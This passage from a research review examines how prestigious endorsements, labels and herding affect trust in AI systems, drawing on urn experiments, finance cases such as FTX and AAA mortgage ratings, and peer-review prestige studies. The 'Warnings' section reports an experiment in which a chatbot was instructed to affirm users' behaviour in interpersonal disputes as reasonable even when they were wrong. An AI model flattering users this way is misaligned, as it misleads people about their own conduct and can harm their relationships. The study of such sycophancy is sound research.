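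Weizsäcker's result fits poorly with the simple idea that observers ignore their own evidence when they see a famous name. In the earlier worked example, an observer with one endorsement and one failed test should put the odds of safety at 1.7 to 1 and adopt the system. The average person in Weizsäcker's data would trust the failed test and reject the system, because those odds are below the 2 to 1 needed to override their own evidence.

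That stubbornness would help everybody else. If every observer applied the 2-to-1 rule and knew that the others did too, the group would settle on the right answer about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if everyone followed the endorser. If the endorser approved an unsafe system, a cascade of adoption would follow 42% of the time instead of every time. Cascades would still start easily. If the first observer adopted the system, a second observer who got a bad result would weigh it against both the endorsement and the first adoption. That would put the odds at 4 to 1, and the second observer would adopt the system too.

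Researchers disagree about how strong the bias is. Weizsäcker estimated even quantities that the experimenters had told the players, such as the accuracy of a draw. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued that this could make rational people look irrational. They later repeated the analysis with more data and a modified method. According to *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), they still found that people overweight their own evidence, but by less than Weizsäcker had thought. Agranov and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by De Filippis and co-authors, in which people overweighted their own evidence only when it conflicted with what others had done, as it would for a nurse who has watched a widely praised program miss three patients.

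In a study of learning in networks, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz found that people also copied too little from neighbours with better information. This matters for endorsements because a famous evaluator knows more than the observer, while the other players in an urn game are strangers whose draws are no better than one's own. Networks with an influential person at the centre did poorly even when that person's information was accurate. They did better when the experimenters gave the central person no private evidence, presumably because that person then had to pass on what the others knew. This fits the theoretical result that a slightly better-informed leader can leave a group worse off.

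Urn experiments only test how people behave when they have evidence and are free to act on it. Every player gets a draw, so no player is like a committee that never received the bad news. Players also have little reason to fear looking foolish. Even if people trust their own evidence under these conditions, nurses in a hospital could trust theirs and still not speak up.

### Counting copied opinions

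People copy others too little when they overweight their own evidence, but they copy too much when they overlook that earlier people's estimates already build on one another, an error called redundancy neglect. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) tested for this error by giving each person a private number and asking them to estimate the sum of that number and all the earlier people's numbers. When people went one at a time, the right method was to add their own number to the last person's estimate, which already included all the earlier numbers. Three quarters of the participants did this. The other quarter neglected the redundancy and copied too much, which did mild harm.

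In a second version, people went four at a time, which made the problem much harder. Suppose the first four people's numbers add up to 10. Each of the next four correctly adds 10 to their own number, so the sum of their four estimates includes the original 10 four times. A ninth person who wants the right total has to add up those four estimates and subtract 30. A higher estimate from the first group therefore becomes a reason to adjust downwards. Participants rarely made this correction. Agranov and colleagues report that participants would have done much better if they had relied only on their own evidence.

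Endorsements of AI systems probably resemble the second version more than the first. Four funds may invest within a few months of one another after reading the same evaluation, and a buyer has no record of what each fund read.

Angrisani and co-authors (2021) tested whether redundancy neglect or overconfidence in one's own evidence better explained people's beliefs. Participants stated their beliefs on a continuous scale, which showed how much weight they gave each piece of evidence. Overconfidence fitted the results better. This doesn't contradict Eyster and colleagues, because most participants in their work handled redundancy well when the sums were easy. Redundancy neglect seems to be a danger when it is hard to work out who copied whom.

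Copying can also help people who already have all the evidence. Agranov and colleagues had 606 participants guess the main colour in an urn that held six balls of one colour and four of the other. Each person received a new draw in each of a game's 20 rounds. In one version, groups of eight saw all of one another's draws. In another, they also saw one another's earlier guesses. The guesses added no information to the draws, so perfect reasoners would have done equally well in both versions, but the participants who saw the guesses did better.

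Participants relied on other people's guesses mostly when the draws were close to evenly split and it was hardest to tell which colour was ahead. The others had in effect done some of the counting for them. A school district with ambiguous test reports might benefit in the same way from knowing what a more careful district had decided.

Agranov and colleagues also ran versions in which people saw other people's guesses but not their draws. Those participants did better than people who worked alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When participants could also see the draws, larger groups did better than smaller ones. A buyer may therefore learn little more from a long list of customers than from a short one, unless the customers' test results come with it.

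### Advice persuades more than example

A certificate or favourable evaluation is closer to advice than to an observed action, because it gives people a judgement of the system, whereas an investment only shows what the investor did. *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) tested whether people treat advice and actions differently.

Eight people each received a private number between −10 and 10 and took turns guessing whether all eight numbers added up to more or less than zero. In one version, each person saw the previous person's guess. In another, they received that person's advice on what to guess, and in a third they got both. A correct guess earned $2, and an adviser earned another $1 if the next person guessed correctly, so sincere advice was in the adviser's interest. In theory, people should advise what they did themselves, so advice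 and actions should be equally informative. Each version had 40 participants or slightly more.

Before seeing their own number, participants chose a cutoff above which they would guess "more than zero". Çelen and colleagues counted participants as following their predecessor if the cutoff made them more likely to give the same answer as the predecessor.

| What people learned about their predecessor | How often they followed | How often they made the better choice, given the information available |
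|---|---|---|
| The predecessor's guess | 44% | 63% |
| The predecessor's advice | 74% | 72% |
| Both | 84% if the two agreed; 60% followed the advice if they differed | 77% |

The figures for guesses alone come from an earlier experiment by Çelen and Kariv, *An Experimental Test of Observational Learning Under Imperfect Information*, which found that people imitate less than theory predicts. Advice partly corrected this, which improved decisions. Çelen and colleagues call the difference a puzzle. They suggest that advisers may think the problem through again before advising, and that people who know this are right to take advice more seriously.

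It is unclear how far this applies to endorsements. The advisers were anonymous peers who earned money when their advice turned out well, whereas a certifier paid by the developer has a different incentive. Participants also had to decide how much weight to give the advice before they saw their own number, so nobody had contrary evidence when they made that decision. Çelen and colleagues also ran a version where people saw their own number first, but it showed them their predecessor's guess instead of advice. When their number pointed the other way, people copied their predecessor 46.5% of the time.

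If the result carries over, wording a press release to present an investment as a recommendation might persuade many more buyers without giving them any new evidence.

### Certificates and labels in AI experiments

Experiments on AI products resemble real endorsements more closely because they attach a seal or a source to something people recognise. They are less controlled because most do not give participants private evidence of a known strength.

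Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people online to imagine that they had inherited some money and could let an adviser invest part of it. For three groups, the adviser was a robo-advisor, a program that makes investments automatically. One of these groups learned nothing about the program's quality. Another read that a reliable agency had certified the program's processes as unbiased. The third read that the program had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input. Here, the property was that the program would take the customer's preferences into account. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

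The seals had almost no effect on how much people said they trusted the adviser, but the median investment was higher with the verified program, at €65,000 compared with €50,000. These amounts can't be taken literally, because the same abstract gives the inheritance as €10,000, but their ratio suggests an increase of about 30%. This is weak evidence that a proof affects people's behaviour without affecting their stated trust, because the difference is only descriptive and the money was imaginary.

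Results had a much clearer effect. When Tausch and colleagues told people whether the investment had succeeded or failed, ratings of trust and dependability changed substantially. Users who can see how a product performs may soon stop caring about its certificate. But their experience wouldn't help much with a failure so rare that most users never see it.

Tausch and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results. AI certification labels also had no effect on trust in a 2024 experiment, but seals on shopping websites increased it in another study. In two large surveys, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors said certifications were very important to them when looking for a financial adviser. People may overestimate how much certificates influence them.

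A simple label had a much larger effect in *Label Over Logic?*, an experiment by Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026). They asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of the same 32 news article comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Four groups saw labels attributing the comments to either a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and a fifth group saw no label.

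Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 out of 5 with no label, 2.53 when the label named an AI and 2.59 when it named an AI with human assistance. The average rose to 3.35 when the label named a human and 3.37 when it named a human with AI assistance. The interaction between label and fallacy had a partial eta squared of .44, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The labels hardly changed the ratings that three language models gave the same comments.

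The participants had the flawed arguments in front of them, so this experiment shows that a label can change how people judge evidence they already have. People who saw the two more trusted labels finished about three minutes sooner, and Nahar and colleagues think they relied on the label and reasoned less carefully. If so, many of them never noticed the flaws, rather than noticing them and trusting the label anyway. A purchasing committee could make the same mistake if it skims a test report because a respected laboratory's name is on the cover. But "written by a human" is not a prestigious credential, so the experiment doesn't show how much more a famous name would add.

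People who lack the expertise to spot a flaw have even less protection. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 300 members of the public answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and the rest by an older language model. Participants found the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would often follow the advice. They also trusted the model's accurate answers more when told that a doctor had given them.

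### Warnings

If a label can make people too trusting, a warning might make them more careful. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who had been in a dispute with someone they knew. Each person discussed the dispute with a chatbot that was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI. A second group saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third saw the same warning with a statement that this can harm relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

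The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their view of its objectivity by 0.11. But neither warning reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right (estimated changes of −0.08 to −0.09 standard deviations) or their willingness to apologise and make amends (−0.01 to +0.06).

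The paper's title draws too sharp a contrast. People's belief that they were right fell by 0.09, almost as much as the chatbot's perceived objectivity, which fell by 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the change in belief runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02. The warnings could have had a small effect on influence that the experiment could not confirm, but a large effect is unlikely.

A notice that the developer had paid for an evaluation might similarly lower people's opinion of the evaluator while leaving most of the evaluation's influence intact. A trial of such a notice would need to measure what people buy as well as whom they say they trust.

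### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gives people private evidence that an AI system failed a test and then varies the prestige of the endorser. The urn experiments control private evidence but involve no famous names, while the AI experiments vary the label but give no participant a private test result. The claim that a prestigious endorsement leads people to overrule their own negative evidence about an AI system is therefore inferred from two separate kinds of experiment.

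An experiment that combined them would not be hard to design. Participants could try a diagnostic program on a few cases with known answers and see it get some of them wrong. The experimenter would then tell one group that a famous university had approved the program and the other that an obscure company had, stating the same accuracy for both endorsers. Any difference between the two groups' decisions would be due to the endorser's name alone. Trials in peer review already use a similar method, varying the author's fame while keeping the manuscript the same.

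Participants could first give a confidential estimate of the chance that the program was safe, then make their decision either in private or in front of a group. This would separate participants whom the endorser had persuaded from those who were protecting their reputation.

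## Evidence from finance: reputable backers, analysts and ratings

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what private information each player received, but nobody knows this about real investors. Romano (2009) reviewed the research on markets in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* and concluded that this makes it hard to tell one cause of herding from another. But markets provide a great many decisions involving real money, and it usually becomes clear later who was right. The most useful studies have found ways to work around the missing information.

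### What a famous backer's name is worth

*Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, 1999) studied young biotechnology firms, whose products are often years from sale. Firms with prominent partners or corporate shareholders went public sooner and at higher valuations than other firms.

Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*, an article about the study, says that the sample held 301 firms and that the benefit depended heavily on a firm's age. Invitron was less than three years old when it went public, and the statistical model predicted that the chemical company Monsanto's stake in it would raise its market value by 91%. Cytogen was six years old and had a similarly respected shareholder, American Cyanamid, but its predicted gain was below 1%. Both figures are predictions, not measured effects. AcaWiki's *Interorganizational endorsements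 and the performance of entrepreneurial ventures* adds that only 121 of the firms went public, so the valuation results come only from those firms.

The age pattern is consistent with investors relying on a partner's name when they have little other information. But a large drug company also has a sales force and knows how to get a product approved, and a young firm probably needs that help more than an old one.

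Selection also complicates the evidence, because good backers pick good firms. Suppose a famous fund's name has no effect on anybody, but 40% of the firms it picks succeed, compared with 10% of other firms. A careless researcher will credit the name for the fourfold difference. Whether the difference comes from the name or from good selection matters to anyone who wants to know if the name itself changes what other people do. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict success, since a backer who chooses well is worth following either way.

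Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation*, avoided much of this problem by comparing different investors' offers to the same company. He surveyed start-ups that had applied to a programme at MIT and found 51 that had received more than one offer in their first professional funding round, 148 in total. Only 43% of these companies took the offer with the highest valuation. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation* describes one that accepted a valuation of $12.5 million from a fund with 33 earlier deals in its field over a higher offer from a fund with nine.

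Offers from investors with above-median experience in a company's industry had about three times the odds of being accepted. These offers also valued the company 10 to 14% lower, so founders gave up a larger share for the same money. Hsu then repeated the analysis using only accepted offers and comparing different companies, as most researchers would have had to do. This reversed the result, and experienced investors seemed to pay more than others, presumably because they had selected better companies.

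Founders evidently think a reputable backer is worth paying for, but Hsu couldn't separate the value of the backer's name from that of its contacts and advice. He collected the data in 2000, when investors were competing to put money into technology companies, so the size of the discount may not apply to other periods. The study also doesn't show that a backer's name misleads anyone.

### Who relies on the name

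Brinster, Hopp and Tykvová (2020), in *The role of strategic alliances in VC exits*, examined which buyers an endorsement influences. They followed 663 American biotechnology companies founded between 2004 and 2008. By 2014, 78 had gone public and 99 had been bought by another company. Someone who buys a few shares in a newly listed company has little reason to pay for an investigation, while a company buying the whole firm has a lot at stake and usually investigates for itself. An alliance with another company should therefore help a firm more when it goes public than when it is bought.

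In the raw data, companies with at least one alliance were 17.5 percentage points more likely to go public than those with none. Brinster and colleagues matched each company that had an alliance with similar companies that didn't, by patents, funding, investors and founding year. The gap fell to 7.9 points, so more than half of it came from differences between the companies. For takeovers, the gap was 3.1 points before matching and 1.1 after, and neither was statistically significant.

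This fits the models in which people rely on others when checking for themselves isn't worth the effort, but it isn't conclusive. Matching can only account for traits that the researchers measured, although Brinster and colleagues calculate that the result for share sales would hold even if an unmeasured difference doubled a company's odds of forming an alliance. Alliances may put off some acquirers, who would have to share rights with the existing partner. The study also counted every alliance, whether or not the partner was famous.

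In the same data, 64% of the companies that went public had an alliance, compared with 31% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. An alliance is therefore some evidence that a company will go public, though the ratio is only half that of the safety endorsement in the earlier worked example. An alliance may be much weaker evidence about whether the company's product is safe.

Endorsements in finance also tend to cluster. Chicago Booth reports that in Stuart and colleagues' sample of biotechnology firms, those with well-known shareholders were more likely to have prominent alliance partners and to hire prestigious investment banks. An investor who treats all three endorsements as independent opinions makes the mistake of redundancy neglect.

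### Analysts who watch one another

Securities analysts publish earnings forecasts and advise investors on which shares to buy. They can see one another's work, and their records are public, so researchers have studied them for decades. Welch (2000), in *Herding among security analysts*, found that a recommendation to buy or sell influences the next two analysts who revise theirs. This influence seemed to come from fresh information in the latest revisions, which gave other analysts a good reason to pay attention to those revisions.

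Welch found that analysts also moved towards the prevailing consensus. If they did so because the consensus contained good information, it should have influenced them more when it correctly predicted the direction of the share price, but it did not. Its influence was stronger when the market was doing well. Welch concluded that analysts were herding on little information, which could make rising markets fragile.

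Two analysts may agree because one followed the other, or because both read the same announcement. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts*, used timing to separate these causes. Suppose one analyst forecasts earnings of $1.00 a share, a second then forecasts $1.10, and the first moves to $1.03, closing 30% of the gap. If the second forecast came a month after the first, news from that month could explain the change, but if it came the next day, there was hardly any news for both to react to. Cohn and Juergens used 1.4 million forecasts made between 1983 and 2009 to estimate how much of the gap analysts would close if no time passed between the two forecasts.

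The result was between 21% and 36%, at least three quarters of the movement in the data as a whole, so most of the movement came from influence rather than shared news. Analysts who were highly ranked or worked for prestigious brokerages had more influence than others.

Two equally accurate forecasters who wanted only to be right should meet halfway, and the first should move more than halfway if the second has already taken the first forecast into account. By that standard, analysts who close only a third of the gap seem to defer too little. Cohn and Juergens cite other studies in which analysts gave too much weight to their own information, as most people did in the urn experiments.

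Cohn and Juergens also looked for reputational herding. Analysts with short track records should have the most to fear from standing out, but they were no more easily influenced than experienced ones. Being easily influenced also did not predict whether an analyst was promoted or left the profession. Experience is an imperfect measure of the fear of standing out, but these results are evidence against reputational herding in a job where one might expect it.

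Investors seem to know that analysts follow one another. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd*, found that share prices react more strongly when a new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it. They studied 71,555 changes of recommendation between 1993 and 2005, according to Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011). Analysts at large brokerages were more likely to herd, so a prestigious employer doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. Buyers of AI products could discount agreement in the same way, but they would first need enough evaluations to learn who tends to follow whom.

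### Moving prices make copying less attractive

In the basic cascade model, the cost of adopting stays the same however many people have already adopted. Romano explains that in stock markets the price can rise as people buy, which can prevent a cascade. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $1 or nothing, and each investor's private information is right two times in three. After two investors have bought, an onlooker should put the chance that the share is worth $1 at 71%. A third investor whose private information is negative would put it at 56%. If the share still costs 50 cents, the third investor buys anyway and a cascade begins. But if the price has risen to 71 cents, the third investor thinks the share is too expensive and sells, so everyone else learns that this investor had negative information.

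Hospitals and schools that buy AI software are more like the investor who pays 50 cents. A vendor's price doesn't rise as buyers grow more confident in the product, so a buyer with private doubts gets no discount. Evidence from stock markets may therefore understate how easily cascades start among these buyers.

Herding can happen even when prices move. Cipriani and Guarino (2014), in *Estimating a Structural Model of Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, modeled a market in which the dealer who sets prices doesn't know whether there was news that day. After a run of purchases, the dealer raises the price cautiously, in case the buyers had no information. Traders who know there was news see that the price has risen too slowly. One of them may then buy despite mildly bad private information, because the earlier purchases are stronger evidence.

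Cipriani and Guarino fitted the model to every trade in shares of the American company Ashland during 1995. On days with news, an average of 2% of informed traders bought against their own information and 4% sold against it. Herding moved the price by an average of 4% of the share's expected value. In an earlier version of the paper (2012), they report that herding was concentrated on certain days. On 11% of the days with news, for example, more than a tenth of informed traders sold against their own information.

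These percentages are inferred from the order of purchases and sales, since nobody observed what any trader privately knew. If the model is wrong about how dealers set prices, they will be wrong too. Still, this is one of the few attempts to measure how often people in a real market set their own evidence aside, and it suggests they do so rarely but with noticeable effects.

In some financial markets, prices don't adjust to each buyer's opinion. *Rational Herding in Microloan Markets* (Zhang and Liu, 2012) studied Prosper, a website where many individuals each lend part of the money a borrower asks for. Loan requests that had already attracted a lot of money attracted more, even after Zhang and Liu controlled for unobserved differences in quality. But the lenders didn't follow blindly. A crowd behind a borrower with a poor credit grade drew in more lenders than a crowd behind a borrower with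 obvious strengths. Lenders apparently reasoned that people funding a borrower with a poor grade must have seen something good that the grade didn't show, whereas obvious strengths were enough to explain the other borrower's funding. An endorsement from the borrower's friends also weakened the effect of the crowd.

By the same reasoning, suppose a fund known for technical caution invested in an AI company. An observer would have more reason to think the fund had found something reassuring in the product if the company's sales were poor than if they were growing quickly.

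### Mortgage securities with the highest rating

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them in layers. Rating agencies, which the sellers paid, gave the top grade, AAA, to most of these securities by value. In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, Adelino (2009) examined whether buyers knew anything beyond the grade. Buyers who suspected trouble would have demanded a higher interest rate, so he tested whether the rates at the time of sale predicted which securities later did badly.

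Among lower-rated securities with the same rating, those with higher initial interest rates were more likely to be downgraded or to default, so buyers had evidently learned something about the risk for themselves. Among AAA securities, initial rates did not predict these outcomes.

The most obvious explanation is that buyers of AAA securities hadn't checked them. A top rating made checking seem pointless, and these buyers often wanted an investment they wouldn't have to think about. If so, they had no bad evidence to overrule. We can't tell from prices whether a few buyers had doubts and ignored them. But if many had been sceptical, their doubts would probably have shown in the interest rates, as those of buyers of riskier securities did.

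Buyers of an AI product with the best available certificate might likewise see no point in testing it.

### FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. By January 2022 its investors valued it at $32 billion. It went bankrupt that November, after secretly passing billions of dollars in customer deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

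FTX's backers were among the best known in the world. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested about $214 million, and Paradigm, another venture capital firm, invested $278 million. Singapore's state-owned investment company Temasek invested $275 million, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested $95 million. Other investors included SoftBank and BlackRock.

Temasek later gave the fullest public account of its due diligence. It said the work took about eight months and covered FTX's audited accounts, regulatory position and cybersecurity. Temasek also interviewed people who knew the company, including other investors. This was a serious effort, but the other investors may have been relying on the same information, and the audit was weak. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the accounting firm Prager Metis of falsely stating that its audits of FTX had met professional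 standards, and of failing to understand the risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda. The firm paid to settle the case.

Paradigm came closer to finding the problem. Its co-founder Matt Huang testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that he had worried about FTX's lack of a proper board and about whether Alameda received special treatment. Bankman-Fried assured him that Alameda did not, and Paradigm invested without investigating further. Gary Wang, another founder of FTX, testified that the exchange's software let Alameda run a negative balance and so, in effect, borrow customers' money. Someone with access to the code had a much better chance of finding this than an outsider reading the accounts.

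At least one investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, was put off. He said after the collapse that his firm had asked FTX to create a board and accept other safeguards, and that FTX had rudely refused. At the time, customers could see who had invested but not who had declined, as in the model where people observe adoptions but not rejections.

A group of managers and staff left Alameda in 2018 after a dispute over how Bankman-Fried ran it. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that several of them had warned leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, that he was dishonest and reckless. According to *Time*, these leaders included the philosopher William MacAskill, and some people in the movement attributed the complaints to ordinary start-up quarrels. MacAskill later advised Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. In March 2022 he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to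 Elon Musk, and when Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The messages became public through a lawsuit.

These warnings concerned Bankman-Fried's character and management, and most of the events behind them took place before FTX existed, so they were not evidence of the later crime. Effective Ventures, a charity that MacAskill helped to lead, said outside lawyers had found no evidence that anyone there knew about the fraud.

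The theory of costly checking fits the investors best. Each had reason to think that the auditors or the other investors had done some of the checking, and the check that mattered would have been slow and intrusive. Huang had private doubts and invested anyway, which looks a little like a cascade, but the reason he gave was Bankman-Fried's assurance, not the example of other investors.

It is harder to say what happened among the people who had heard the warnings. They may have judged the complaints weak and overruled the evidence. The arrival of famous investors may later have convinced them that they had been right, much like in a cascade. Or they may have kept quiet about their doubts to avoid looking foolish or starting a public fight. Some also worked with a fund that was giving away large sums, so they had something to lose besides their reputations. Only records from the time, such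 as private messages or notes of what people believed, could distinguish these explanations. Accounts written after the collapse are less reliable, since everyone involved has a reason to remember events in a flattering way.

The speed of FTX's collapse also doesn't show whether trust in the exchange was a cascade. In early November 2022, a news site published details of Alameda's finances, a rival exchange said it would sell its holdings of FTX's digital token, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX was bankrupt nine days after the first story. This fits a cascade, which is supposed to break easily when bad news becomes public. But customers who still trusted FTX also had good reason to withdraw once others were doing so, because the last in the queue might get nothing.

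### How AI safety claims differ

FTX's customers could test its central claim by withdrawing their money, and when enough of them tried at once, the claim proved false within days. Holders of mortgage securities discovered the problem more slowly, as homeowners stopped paying. Users of AI systems have no similar test for rare failures. If a hospital program makes a fatal error once in every 100,000 uses, a hospital that uses it 10,000 times a year would see one case every ten years on average, and the staff might well blame it on something else.

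People in finance can also gain from disagreeing. An investor who thinks a company is overvalued can bet against its shares, and the market reacts more to an analyst who breaks from the consensus. Even with these rewards for scepticism, the errors in mortgage ratings and at FTX lasted for years. A nurse who correctly doubts a piece of software earns nothing from it, so there is little reason to expect false claims about AI safety to be corrected faster.

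The tendency to leave checking to others probably carries over from finance to AI. A large hospital chain choosing one system for all its wards is like a company taking over another, because both can afford their own investigation and have a lot to lose. A small clinic is more like someone buying a few shares. If the comparison holds, famous names will most influence the buyers least able to test the product.

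An endorser's reputation may be a weaker safeguard for AI than it is in finance. Hsu sets out three conditions for trusting a certifier, drawn from earlier work by Booth and Smith. The certifier must have a reputation that a false certificate would damage, that reputation must be worth more than the certifier could gain from one false certificate, and the company must pay to use it. Venture capitalists can meet these conditions when they certify that a company is a good investment. FTX's backers, for example, lost their money and were publicly embarrassed. But a fund that backs an AI company with an unsafe product may still make a large profit, which will improve its reputation as an investor.

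## Evidence from science: author prestige, citation and peer review

Experiments in peer review can come close to isolating the effect of prestige, because a journal can send one manuscript to many reviewers and change only the name on it. Nobody can make the same comparison for a start-up by watching it raise money both with and without a famous investor. A reviewer who thinks better of a paper because of who wrote it is acting much like a buyer who thinks better of a product because of who backed it, although a famous author is not quite an endorser, since the author made the work being judged.

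### One manuscript under different names

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) provides the cleanest test of how an author's prestige affects peer review. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look up its authors.

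The main comparison uses 313 reviewers whose invitations named nobody. They learned the author's name, if at all, only from the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Compared with no name, Smith's name roughly tripled the odds that a reviewer would let the paper go forward, and Inoua's name halved them.

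Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had the same data. They gave the figures and tables better ratings too. This resembles the earlier experiment in which people rated fallacious comments as more logical when a label named a human author. The reviewers probably read the evidence differently, rather than noticing weaknesses and keeping quiet about them. They had little to gain from flattery, since Smith would never learn who wrote which report.

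The reviewers may have been justified in favouring Smith. Nobody knows how good the paper was, and a laureate's record is some evidence about calculations that a reviewer has no time to check. Using that record to judge a table the reviewer can see is harder to defend.

The experiment used only one paper, and reviewers who weren't shown an author's name were almost evenly split on it, which probably made the name more influential. Journals also often name the author when they invite reviewers. When Huber and colleagues named Inoua in the invitation, the people who agreed to review were less harsh, and Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

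In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly split the reviewers for a conference on web search into two groups. Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not, though some papers received only three reviews. Tomkins and colleagues used the second group's scores as a measure of each paper's quality, then tested whether a famous name predicted a favourable review from the first group beyond what quality would explain.

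Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by 1.63, and having an author from a top university multiplied them by 1.58. Having an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10, about as much as raising the paper's quality by nearly one standard deviation.

These estimates could be too high. Reviewers had some choice over which papers they received, and those who saw names asked for more papers from top institutions. The quality measure was also noisy, since the scores of two reviewers who saw no names had a correlation of only 0.38. If papers from top companies were better, a noisy measure would miss part of the difference, and the analysis would attribute that part to the name. However, the manuscripts themselves carried no names in either group, which may have weakened the effect.

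Older experiments had mixed results. In one described by Tomkins and colleagues, Okike and co-authors sent reviewers a fabricated study under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The 119 reviewers were more favourable if they could see the names. But in Blank's 1991 experiment with 1,498 papers at an economics journal, hiding names made no significant difference for authors from the top or bottom institutions. Authors from mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were.

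The best-known study of author prestige in peer review is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Peters and Ceci took twelve published papers by prestigious authors and resubmitted them to the same journals under false names from obscure institutions. Three journals noticed the resubmission, and eight of the other nine rejected the papers, often for serious flaws in method. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, and reviewers disagree so much that some of the eight might have been rejected under those names too. When an AI conference put some submissions through two parallel reviews, the results implied that a second review would accept only 38 to 64% of the papers accepted in the first.

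### Names and attention

An author's name can also affect whether people read the work at all. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, measured this at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a community of engineers that writes technical standards for the internet. The IETF announced every new proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, clerks who were short of time sometimes replaced authors' names in the announcement with "et al." Anyone who opened the proposal could still see the full list on its first page.

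Simcoe and Waguespack counted authors as high-status if they had chaired an IETF working group, a role similar to editing a journal. The IETF eventually published about 7% of the 3,719 proposals from individuals. Proposals that visibly named a chair were 10 percentage points more likely to be published, and hiding the chair's name behind "et al." removed 6.6 of those points. Clerks used "et al." most in busy periods, when any proposal might have had a lower chance of publication, so Simcoe and Waguespack subtracted the effect of hiding less prominent names.

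By this estimate, two thirds of the advantage of having a chair as an author came from the chair's name appearing in an email. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), puts it at up to three quarters. Only 127 of the proposals had a chair whose name was hidden, so the figure is imprecise. When Simcoe and Waguespack also accounted for authors' earlier publications, hiding the name of an author with a strong publication record made a difference, but hiding a chair's name did not. Readers may have been responding more to authors' past work than to their rank.

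The IETF received about 80 new or revised proposals a week, averaging 23 pages each, and few people could have read them all. Proposals with a chair's name in the announcement came up on more mailing lists, where other engineers could suggest improvements. Hiding names had no effect on 1,326 proposals that working groups had more or less commissioned, which got closer attention regardless of who wrote them.

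Simcoe and Waguespack also checked whether the IETF held famous authors to a lower standard. If it did, the proposals it published from chairs should have been worse on average. Patents cited them about as often as other authors' proposals, and the results for academic articles were inconclusive. Using authors' names to choose what to read seems to have been fairly sensible.

At the IETF, a respected name led people to examine a proposal. In Huber's experiment too, 39% of researchers who answered the invitation agreed to review the paper when Smith was named as its author, compared with 31% when no author was named. An investor's name could make buyers less likely to examine an AI product if they conclude that somebody else has already done so.

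### When an award changes an author's status

Famous scientists may get more credit because they do better work or have more money to do it with. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, separated these explanations from the effect of prestige itself by looking at papers published before their authors became more prestigious. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy American funder, appoints leading biomedical scientists as investigators. An appointment cannot improve a paper that is already published, so any extra citations should come from the author's new status.

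Azoulay and colleagues paired each of these papers with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the appointment. The two papers in each pair came from the same journal and year, and had received citations at nearly the same rate until the appointment.

Overall, the appointment produced a slight rise in citations that soon faded. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed little or no gain. Papers from the year before it gained about 24 citations over ten years, compared with an average total of 68 for the matched papers. The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump*, a news report on the study's later published version, gives a smaller increase of 12% for papers from just before the appointment.

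The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and most of it went to papers on newer topics. Prestige therefore had the most influence when readers had the least other information for judging a paper. A safety claim about a new AI system is more like a recent paper on an unfamiliar topic than a paper scientists have used for years. The study may also understate the effect of prestige in general, because the scientists in the comparison group were already distinguished.

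### Hiding names

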